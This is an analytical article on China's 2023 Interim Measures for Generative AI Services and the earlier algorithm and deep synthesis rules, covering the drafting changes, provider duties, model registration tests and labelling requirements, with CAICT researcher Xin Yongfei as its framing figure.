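# Xin Yongfei on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

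## Xin Yongfei, his institute and China's algorithm rules before 2023

Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) is a Chinese policy researcher whose known career has been at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that advises the government. China published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 13 July 2023 and brought them into force on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a first version for comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft) and leads enforcement of the final version. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the Interim Measures as the first department rules in China on the supply and use of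 generative AI. However, two older sets of rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media, already covered a good part of what a chatbot does.

### Xin and CAICT

The main source on Xin's career is *Xin Yongfei*, a short, undated profile from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It lists him as vice director of CAICT's policy and economy research department, with the professional title of senior engineer. He sat on an expert group on communication business and management that advises a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and on another advisory group for internet applications. He had also carried out research projects for MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

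Xin's recorded policy work was on industry. According to the profile, he contributed to Made in China 2025, the plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing, and Internet Plus, a programme to spread internet technology through older industries. His main fields are listed as the growth of the communications industry, high-tech industrial policy and the merging of manufacturing with information technology. The profile does not mention content control or algorithm law. His career is weak evidence of his opinions, though it might suggest that he reads AI rules from the point of view of the firms that must follow them.

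Searches under his name found no text by Xin on the Interim Measures, the April draft or the two earlier sets of rules, and no record of the post he held in 2023 or holds now. The searches did not cover the archives of the CAC, CAICT, *People's Daily* and *Economic Daily*, where a commentary on these rules would most likely appear, so he may well have written one. Until one is found, nobody can fairly attribute a view of these rules to him.

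Xin's institute, CAICT, belongs to MIIT. ITU's profile of a colleague, *ZHANG Chunfei*, lists her employer as "CAICT of MIIT" and places her in its Institute of Policy and Economics, where she works on the development and regulation of the communications industry. Senior officials also move between the two bodies. In September 2026, for example, the State Council, China's cabinet, made CAICT's former president Yu Xiaohui a vice-minister of MIIT, as C114通信网 reported in *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

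CAICT's work on AI ranges from market research to legal drafting. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* came out before the launch of ChatGPT and discusses at length the uses of generative AI in online shopping, film and television, and news. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the institute, joined a group of academics in proposing an AI statute. Zhang, Yang and colleagues published it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft with no official standing. The institute also presents Chinese policy to foreigners. With the China Institute of International Studies, it produced *中国的人工智能行业治理* (2026), a report on the ideas, institutions and practice of Chinese AI governance. The report's stated purpose is international exchange on governance rules, and its abstract is supportive in tone, crediting China with "steadily" advancing AI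 governance.

### What an expert commentary is

Chinese regulators' new rules usually come with two kinds of explanation. The official kind comes from the regulator. For the Interim Measures, the CAC answered reporters' questions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* and gave three grounds for acting. The first was an instruction from the Communist Party's Politburo to value general-purpose AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The second was the harms that had come with the technology: false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias. The third was the need to carry out existing laws. Most of the remaining answers restate the articles of the Measures.

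The other kind is the expert commentary (*zhuanjia jiedu*), which a professor or institute researcher signs and which often appears on the regulator's own channels. The day after the Interim Measures came out, CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's international arm, reported on one by Xu Ke, a law scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Xu's article, which had run on the official WeChat account of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), argued that China was taking its own path, in contrast to the European Union's focus on risk. The CAC's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* is a similar essay on the legal theory behind the regulator's earlier algorithm rules.

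Such a piece is not legally binding, so a company cannot rely on Xu's reading in a dispute with the CAC, which can depart from it at any time. The writer has more freedom than an official and can compare China with other countries or suggest what should come next. But the CAC chooses what appears on its own account and has no reason to choose a hostile piece.

Someone at CAICT has a closer tie to the government than a university professor does, because the institute's parent ministry, MIIT, was among the bodies that issued the Interim Measures. Xin would be explaining rules that this ministry helped make. A commentary from that position can be good evidence of what the ministries wanted industry to hear, and sometimes of what they plan next. It is weak evidence of whether the rules work, and its praise is not the judgment of an independent critic.

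### Laws, department rules and standards

In China, laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. Department rules (*bumen guizhang*) rank below both. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC write them, and they must have a basis in a higher-ranking text. All three sets of rules discussed here are department rules. Titles are little help in telling the ranks apart. The State Council's older Measures for the Management of Internet Information Services are an administrative regulation and the Interim Measures are department rules, but both are called "measures" (*banfa*).

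The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that China has passed no law aimed directly at AI. Regulators rely instead on three general statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 1 of the Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) cites these three and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats the inclusion of the fourth law as a reminder that the measures are a regulation, not a law.

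The difference in rank shows most clearly in the penalties. For most breaches of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the authorities must first apply any sanction provided by a law or higher regulation, according to an English text of the penalty clause in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. If there is no such sanction, the rules provide for a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the breach. If the provider then fails to comply, or the case is serious, they provide for a suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. That fine is trivial for a large platform, so the regulator's leverage comes mainly from the suspension and from higher-ranking laws. A text of higher rank might also settle questions that a ministry could hardly settle alone. The scholars' draft law, for example, would set out when developers, providers and users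 are liable for misuse and would permit training on copyrighted works in most cases.

Technical standards rank below the rules and fill in the detail. By September 2025 China had issued 30 national standards for AI and was preparing 84 more, according to HSF Kramer, an international law firm. One of them sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, including procedures for keeping personal information out of training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In a note to the translation, CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The doubt is reasonable, though a regulator that decides which services may open to the public can give a standard more force than its legal rank suggests.

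Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe China's AI regulation as an interplay of fragmented laws, technical standards and separate regimes for particular sectors. In their two case studies, self-driving cars and financial AI, local pilot projects came before national standards. The CAC has instead regulated online services one technology at a time, and it has continued to do so since 2023. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued provisional measures on AI services that simulate human companionship. These are the first national rules of their kind anywhere, according to the University of Cologne's law blog.

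The official texts give these dates for the first three sets in that series:

| Rules | Draft for comment | Order signed | In force | Bodies behind the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions (Order No. 9) | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, market regulator |
| Deep synthesis provisions (Order No. 12) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
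| Interim Measures (Order No. 15) | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, MIIT and five others |

The generative AI rules went from draft to signature in three months, against ten for deep synthesis. MIIT appears in every row.

### The algorithm recommendation provisions

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) applies the rules to anyone who uses "algorithm recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. It defines the term with a list that begins with algorithms that generate or synthesise content and also includes personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and the systems that dispatch drivers and couriers. A text generator is not a recommendation algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the definition has covered text generators since the rules took effect in March 2022, well before most people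 had used a modern chatbot.

Complaints that platforms had turned algorithms against their own users prompted the rules. China Electronics News (2022), a trade newspaper, used a play on words, writing that *suanfa* (algorithms) had sunk into *suanji* (scheming). It quoted Su Hua, co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, as saying that an algorithm carries the values of the people behind it and that its defects are defects of value. Zheng Hao, one of the experts in the article, wanted regulators to put algorithms in a "cage". He proposed that they assess algorithms at every stage from design to use and test them for fairness, transparency and restraint in the use of data. He also asked for a system that sorts algorithms by type and level of risk, with separate rules for each group and an accompanying register. Chinese regulators call this approach supervision by category and grade, and it is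 also a principle of the 2023 Interim Measures.

Several duties address specific grievances. Platforms may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and those that dispatch workers must protect the workers' pay and rest. Users must have a convenient way to switch recommendations off. This last requirement drew the most attention when the rules took effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese article published in translation by CSIS, hailed it as a world first and discussed the difficulties of putting it into practice. The provisions also introduced algorithm filing, which requires some providers to register their algorithms with the CAC.

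The CAC issued the draft algorithm rules alone. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, gathered responses from three specialists, including Toner (2021), in *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*. The final version gave other authorities a share in enforcement. In the notes to their English text, *Translation*, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) listed "more bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes and named MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, as one of the newcomers. In 2023 the CAC again issued the draft generative AI rules alone, and seven bodies issued the final version together. Because MIIT joined between the draft and the final version both times, a CAICT researcher had somewhat more room to criticise the drafts than the final versions.

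### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for a category that includes deepfakes, covers the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. *虚拟数字人系列之六* (Duan, Xu and Wang, 2022) lists six groups of techniques in the draft. It is a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun for companies that build virtual human characters. It also shows that three earlier sets of rules, on online content, on internet audio and video, and on recommendation algorithms, had each dealt with synthetic material in general terms. The new provisions defined the technology and assigned responsibility for it.

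The worry behind the rules was impersonation. Shuai (2023) counts deepfakes, which swap one person's face or voice for another's, among the most controversial uses of deep synthesis, but grants that the technology has commercial value. Shuai's newspaper commentary, *Deep synthesis must be kept in check to prevent its misuse*, appeared some months after the rules took effect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) puts the agency in charge of coordination, with the telecommunications and police authorities supervising within their own fields. The provisions bind more kinds of people than the algorithm rules do, covering the companies that run a service, those that supply its technology and the people who use it. Article 6 bars providers and users from making or spreading fake news with deep synthesis tools, and requires anyone who reposts synthetic news to take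 it from a legally recognised source. Article 4 requires services to keep to the correct political direction and the correct guidance of public opinion. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists duties to conduct security assessments and to notify people whose biometric information is being edited.

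Synthetic faces and voices prompted the rules, which also cover text. Article 17 requires a prominent label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. In the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the first services it lists are "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" that imitate a human author. The heads of the three issuing bodies signed the order on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the provisions came into force in January 2023, a company running a public chatbot in China was subject to both them and the algorithm recommendation provisions.

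## From the April 2023 draft to the July measures

The CAC took comments on the April draft until 10 May 2023. Its leadership approved a revised text on 23 May, before the final order of 10 July. Without a statement by Xin on either version, a comparison has to rely on the two texts and on other people's interpretations, including that of one of his colleagues at CAICT.

### What the draft asked for

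The most detailed study of the change is *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima 2025), a discussion paper by a law scholar at Kobe University. Kawashima doubts that the draft was a hasty response to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, because the draft's articles on pre-training, later tuning and human data labelling show a good grasp of how developers build such models. He thinks the CAC started work on it when ChatGPT went beyond what the deep synthesis provisions could cover.

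The trouble came from Article 4, which required generated content to be true and accurate, and Article 7, which required providers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. A language model produces probable text, some of which is false. Kawashima points out that the draft, read strictly, did not allow even one invented fact.

People in the industry said so quickly. About two weeks after the draft came out, Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, told a conference at Renmin University that accuracy requirements clashed with the way the technology works. She wanted regulators to focus initially on illegal uses. At the same event, Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer who later helped to write the scholars' AI law, said that a blanket demand for truthful data and outputs conflicted to some extent with the nature of generative AI. Kawashima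 cites both remarks. Cheng's fairly mild objection is the closest thing to a CAICT view of the draft, but nothing shows whether Xin shared it.

### The main changes

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft into English. Cai Peng, of the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, set the Chinese draft beside the final text article by article. The two versions differ most on these points:

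| Point | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China (Art. 2) | Serving the public in mainland China; research and internal use fall outside (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to raise quality and strengthen the same four properties (Art. 7) |
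| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| After a violation | Filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
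| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no higher law covers (Art. 20) | No separate fine (Art. 21) |
| Encouragement | One article of general support (Art. 3) | Two fuller articles in a new chapter on development and governance (Arts. 5 and 6) |

The draft's sentence on scope referred to services to the public, so a laboratory with no public product could have argued that it was exempt. The final text makes that exclusion explicit. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, describe the revision as substantial. In the Chinese version of their article, the three Han Kun lawyers write that the exclusion lightens the burden on developers and reassures companies that want a model only for their own staff. The regulator can still regulate the development stage, because Article 7 applies to the data used to build a model once a company opens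 it to the public.

The CAC also dropped "code" from the list of outputs in Article 2, as Han Kun's marked-up comparison shows. The list still ends with "etc.", so a public coding assistant is probably covered anyway.

The new wording on data and accuracy matters more in practice. Under the draft, a false answer could itself be a breach, whereas under the final text the issue is whether the provider took effective measures. Kawashima concludes that the regulator will now tolerate some made-up content. But the Measures do not define "effective", so the authorities and the people who write technical standards will largely decide what it means. Article 7 also became stricter, because a provider must now use foundation models, as well as data, from lawful sources. This adds a burden for small companies that build their products on someone else's model.

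The three-month deadline had a similar flaw to the accuracy rule. Providers had three months to stop a model from producing the same kind of content again, which retraining cannot guarantee. The final version instead requires them to act promptly and correct the model, which gives them more time for the engineering. They must also report the matter to the authorities, a step the draft's article did not include, so they are less likely to be able to deal with the problem quietly.

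Large companies gained little from the removal of the fine. It was small, the same as the one in the algorithm recommendation provisions, and penalties in higher-ranking laws still apply. The Personal Information Protection Law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover. Where no higher law provides a penalty, the authorities can still issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

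Article 3 of the draft already supported home-grown innovation in basic technology, wider use of AI and international cooperation, and it favoured "secure and trustworthy" software and data. Kawashima notes that Chinese procurement documents often use that phrase to mean domestic products. Articles 5 and 6 of the final text keep these provisions and add the sharing of computing power, the opening of public data and a part for China in writing international rules on generative AI. The articles only encourage and promote these aims, without setting a budget or giving any company a right to computing time or data.

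Some edits did not favour industry. The first article of the draft gave its purpose as the healthy development and orderly use of generative AI. The final version adds national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations, as Cai's table shows. A new article also lets the authorities have technical measures taken against services supplied from abroad that break Chinese rules.

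### Inclusive and prudent supervision

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. It also subjects generative AI services to inclusive and prudent supervision and to supervision by category and grade. Article 3 of the draft contained neither of these two supervision phrases.

"Inclusive and prudent" (*baorong shenshen*) came from earlier policy on the internet economy. Kawashima traces its use in the treatment of large platforms, against which China hardly enforced its competition law before 2020. At the end of that year the leadership changed course and adopted a new slogan about preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital", and in 2021 the competition authorities pursued Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan. By the spring of 2022 the stock market had slumped and the zero-Covid policy had hurt growth, and the leadership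 turned back towards innovation and jobs. The phrase's inclusion in a binding rule might reassure AI companies somewhat, although the same principle did not prevent the 2021 campaign.

Commentators in the official press saw the principle as a change in how the state governs. Gong (2023) interviewed two of them for *Science and Technology Daily* in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*. Yin Ximing, who teaches innovation management at the Beijing Institute of Technology, contrasted the Chinese approach with Western rules built on punishment or risk management. In his view, a registration system lets companies innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety, and it suits a technology that changes faster than administrative systems can. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University also considered the approach more flexible and suited to effects that nobody can predict.

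Yin overstates the contrast between Chinese and Western regulation. He concedes that China also classifies and grades services, as he says Western regulators do. His account also relies heavily on registration being undemanding, which depends on what the CAC requires before it accepts a registration.

The Measures do not specify how much error the regulator should tolerate, for how long, or what would make it intervene. Scholars have been filling this gap. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境?*, a 2025 Chinese journal article, starts from the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and hard to control once they are plain. It proposes to turn Article 3's "inclusive and prudent" principle into a working system with clear duties, room for trial and error, public participation, and review, none of which Article 3 provides.

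### Supervision by category and grade

Chinese digital law was already sorting things by type and then by level of risk (*fenlei fenji*) before the Interim Measures. The Data Security Law applies this approach to data, and the algorithm recommendation provisions apply it to services. Those provisions also list what the authorities should consider: the power to shape opinion or mobilise the public, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and the degree of influence over users' behaviour. The Interim Measures give no such list. They do not name the categories, fix the number of grades or state which duties a low-risk service is exempt from. Providers of a homework helper and a general chatbot could reasonably expect different treatment, but they cannot determine from Article 3 alone what that treatment would be.

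Under Article 16, the ministries are to write grading rules or guidelines for the sectors they oversee. More than three years later, no general set of such rules for generative AI appears to exist. In June 2026, Guo Jianan, writing in the Chinese journal *Science and Management*, was still recommending graded supervision as part of a system yet to be built.

In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a *Framework for AI Safety Governance*, which HSF Kramer lists among China's AI standards documents. The framework divides risks into those in the AI itself and those that come from its use, and matches technical measures to each. Kawashima expects it to influence grading, though it is non-binding guidance.

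Research ethics rules come closer to a binding grading system. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments issued measures requiring a second, expert review for projects on a special list. According to Kawashima, two entries on that list concern AI: systems able to mobilise or steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with a risk to safety or health. In 2026 MIIT and nine other departments added AI-specific rules, including strict expert review of high-risk activities, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). However, these rules grade research and development projects, not the services that Article 16 covers.

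The CAC has meanwhile regulated products by category. Its 2026 measures on AI companions treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk, as the University of Cologne's blog explains. The measures give these products their own rules but leave open how they rank against other products.

A national AI law could settle the matter. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The National People's Congress then included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The plans do not commit China to a particular system of grades. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which Legal 500 also describes, puts AI governance into a statute. It requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision,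 but sets no detailed duties for companies.

Unofficial drafts go further. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates a proposal from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that combines graded management with a "negative list" of activities that need a permit. Only Chinese legal entities could apply for one. The proposal came out on the day the Interim Measures took effect and repeats their phrase "inclusive and prudent". The rival scholars' draft of 2024, which CAICT helped to write, also uses the phrase, but Kawashima finds it focused more on promoting the industry through computing infrastructure, open-source software and tax relief.

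Calls for an AI statute have continued. In its recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, the Communist Party asked for better laws, policies, standards and ethical norms on AI, according to China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, argued for AI legislation in *Legal Daily* in December 2025.

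If China does introduce grades, they may differ from Europe's. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels, from prohibited to minimal risk, largely by the danger to people's rights. Kawashima thinks China borrowed the idea of grading from the EU but will rank services mainly by their threat to social stability and party rule. The algorithm recommendation provisions support this view, since public opinion is the first grading factor they list.

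### How sharp a turn it was

On the day of publication, Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called the final text much more supportive than expected. They noted that Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies the day before. Kawashima goes further and describes an abrupt change from a text about control to one that allows for innovation.

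Kawashima attributes the change to a struggle inside the state. The CAC is closely tied to the party's propaganda department and wrote the draft with public opinion in mind. He presumes that AI companies and other ministries pushed back. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo met and gave the instruction that the CAC later cited among its grounds for the Measures, which put innovation ahead of risk. Six other bodies then joined the CAC as issuers, and a new clause in Article 16 recognised their powers. The weakest part of his account is the suggestion that the army, normally on the side of security, may have backed innovation because of AI's military uses.

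The rest is persuasive, though mostly circumstantial. The Politburo meeting shows what the leadership wanted, and the conference remarks show that industry and CAICT had objections, but no published record connects either to a particular edit. Kawashima also places the whole change in the six weeks before the CAC's approval on 23 May, but another seven weeks passed before the order of 10 July, and the other ministries may have won further changes in that time.

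Angela Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation, argued in 2024 that China's AI rules also work as policy signals, and that Beijing used the Interim Measures to tell companies and officials it wanted the industry to grow. On this view, the vague promises in Articles 5 and 6 are useful even if nobody can enforce them. Kawashima notes that local governments have offered their own money, including a 100-billion-yuan AI fund in Shenzhen and grants of up to 20 million yuan in Shanghai. But he describes them as acting in step with central AI policy as a whole, so the spending is poor evidence that the signal came from the Measures themselves. He agrees with Zhang on the direction of the change, but focuses more on who won the argument within the government than on what the result conveyed to everyone else.

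*A Red Flag*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, disputes the view that the Measures are lenient. It treats them as a product of political caution and discusses liability that depends on outcomes. The final text partly supports this reading. The CAC relaxed the rule on factual accuracy, which providers now only have to work towards, but it kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism, which it tied more clearly to what existing law forbids. Kawashima accepts that the Measures leave ample room for controlling opinion, and he warns that policy could suddenly tighten again if the leadership came to see AI as a threat to the regime's stability.

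## What providers must do, and how filing has worked since August 2023

The July 2023 text of the Interim Measures is less strict for providers than the draft was, but it still imposes many duties on them, mostly in Articles 4 and 7 to 15. Article 17 also requires an assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. Without a commentary by Xin, the best guides to the purpose of these duties are the wording, official commentary and the lawyers who advise the companies.

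### Duties by article

Article 4 binds both users and providers of a service. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or "false and harmful". Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, from algorithm design to the running of the service. They may not use an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to build a monopoly.

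A chatbot company's heaviest duty probably comes from the first sentence of Article 9, which makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Under Chinese rules in force since 2020, a platform must manage what its users post and remove what is illegal, while a producer is responsible for the content it makes. A company therefore cannot easily defend a banned answer by saying that a user asked for it.

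Article 7 requires providers to train only on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property. They also need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, one such ground is that the information is already public and the use stays within a reasonable scope. The Measures do not settle whether training a commercial model on scraped web pages is reasonable, or whether training on a copyrighted book without permission infringes the copyright.

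Article 8 covers data annotation, which means marking or rating the examples that a model learns from. Providers must write clear and workable rules for annotators, train them, and check samples of their work for accuracy. Annotators' ratings help determine which answers a chatbot tends to give, so the rules they follow can help a regulator understand why a model behaves as it does. Article 19 lets inspectors ask for those rules, along with the source, size and type of the training data and an explanation of how the algorithm works. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

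Once the service is running, Article 11 bars the provider from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping or sharing inputs that identify a user. Users can ask to see, correct or delete their information. Article 14, however, requires a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with the service to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the matter. The two articles are compatible because Article 11 forbids only unlawful retention, but a provider has to decide in advance which conversations it will store and for how long.

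Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures to stop minors from relying too heavily on a service or becoming addicted to it. It sets no age or time limit, whereas China's video game rules have restricted minors to about three hours a week since 2021. The same article requires providers to publish the intended users and uses of a service. Article 15 requires a convenient complaints channel with published deadlines for a reply, and under Article 18 users can also complain to the authorities.

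### Assessment, filing and registration

Article 17 covers only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase the Measures do not define. The 2018 security assessment rules from the CAC and the police ministry list forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, livestreams and any other service that gives the public a channel for its views or can move people to act. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit this description well, but most companies offering a general chatbot have treated themselves as covered. Two Han Kun lawyers, Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call the assessment and the filing the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

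In its 2022 commentary on the algorithm rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China cited national security as the reason for singling out this group. It presented the extra duties as an example of supervision by category and grade. It also said that algorithm filing serves to collect information for the regulator, inform the public, and encourage companies to govern themselves, but acknowledged that the system still needed refinement.

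The first step is a security assessment under the 2018 rules. A company assesses its own service before launch and sends a report to the CAC and the police, who may inspect the service if they find the report unsatisfactory.

Algorithm filing follows Article 24 of the algorithm recommendation provisions (translated by Toner and colleagues). A provider has ten working days after starting a service to submit its name, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. It must report changes within ten working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within twenty working days. The CAC has thirty working days to record a complete filing and issue a filing number, which the provider must display.

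The written rules would let a company launch its chatbot and file the algorithm a week later, but in practice the CAC has also required companies to register the model itself before opening it to the public. No article of the Measures mentions this step, and the CAC appears to treat it as a way of carrying out the security assessment in Article 17. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with its assessment report, annotation rules, test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials test the model, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. A company that only connects its product to a registered model can use a lighter local procedure called recording (*dengji*).

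| Procedure | Basis | Timing | What the authorities look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Article 17 and the 2018 assessment rules | Before launch | The company's own report on risks and safeguards |
| Algorithm filing | Article 17 and Article 24 of the algorithm recommendation provisions | Within ten working days of launch | Completeness of the documents |
| Model registration | CAC practice under Article 17 | Before launch | The documents and the model's answers |
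| Local recording | CAC practice | Before launch | Use of a model that is already registered |

The national cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in a technical document in February 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

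These tests weaken Yin Ximing's argument in *Science and Technology Daily* that a registration system leaves companies free to innovate. Algorithm filing fits his description fairly well, but model registration is much closer to a licence, because a company that fails the tests cannot launch its service.

The distinction matters in Chinese law because, under the Administrative Licensing Law, department rules such as the Interim Measures cannot create a new licence. Scholars already disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing, the simpler procedure. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that these disputes have held back its use, and also criticises the unclear limits on what companies must submit and the lack of a proper system for publishing it. Liu would classify filing as an administrative fact, roughly an official act that records something without changing anyone's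 rights. That might work for algorithm filing, but it would be hard to apply to a registration that determines whether the public can use a product.

### The first approvals and the growth in numbers

Enforcement had started before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China. According to Xie and Zhao, its notice to developers cited the deep synthesis provisions and the lack of required permits, including one from MIIT.

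The first approvals came about two weeks after the Measures took effect. In late August eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their large models to the Chinese public, as Asian Legal Business reported. The speed suggests that officials had been reviewing these models for some time. By late March 2024, when the CAC prepared its first public list, 117 services had registered. The CAC later put the total at 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025.

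Use grew even faster. China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, 266 million more than six months earlier, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report covered by Cao (2025) in *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise*. Registration did not stop the market from growing. The registration figures are less useful for judging the burden on small companies, because the lists leave out companies that applied unsuccessfully, gave up or never applied.

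The national standard on basic safety requirements, published in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November that year, has also given the procedure a firmer written basis. According to CSET, it is much more detailed than an earlier draft, including procedures to keep copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. That is stricter than Article 7, which only forbids infringement. The standard is officially voluntary, but a company that ignores it takes a risk when it applies to register a model.

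### Where the three sets of rules meet

Labelling shows most clearly how the Interim Measures depend on the older rules. Article 12, a single sentence, requires providers to label images, video and other generated content in accordance with the deep synthesis provisions, so a company has to consult Articles 16 and 17 of those provisions. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use of the content. In the text on CYRILLA, Article 17, the rule on prominent labels, covers chatbot conversations, which Article 12 does not name, as well as synthetic and imitated voices.

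These provisions did not specify where to put the label. The standards committee issued a practice guide on labelling methods in August 2023, which HSF Kramer lists among China's AI standards documents. Detailed binding rules followed in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 14 March 2025 and in force from 1 September. They require both explicit and implicit labels. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text beside an answer or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic and which company produced it.

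The labelling rules also apply to social media and other content platforms, which must check the metadata of uploaded files and label a file as synthetic if its metadata identifies it as such. If the metadata has no mark but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the file as suspected synthetic content. A provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months. This exception is useful to film studios and advertising agencies, but users could also evade the rule by falsely promising to label the content.

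The labelling rules apply to companies covered by any of the three earlier sets of rules and require them to include labelling materials in their filings and assessments. This "small-incision" approach, as Legal 500 calls it, lets the CAC respond quickly to a new product, but one chatbot can be subject to several sets of rules with slightly different duties.

Some of that overlap undoes changes made between the April draft and the final text. The final text dropped the draft's fine, but Digital Policy Alert's text of the algorithm recommendation provisions lists Article 24, on filing, among the articles whose breach can lead to a fine of the same size. A chatbot company that never files its algorithm might therefore still be fined. The final text also dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identities, but Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions has a similar requirement,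 so most chatbot companies still have to check users' identities.

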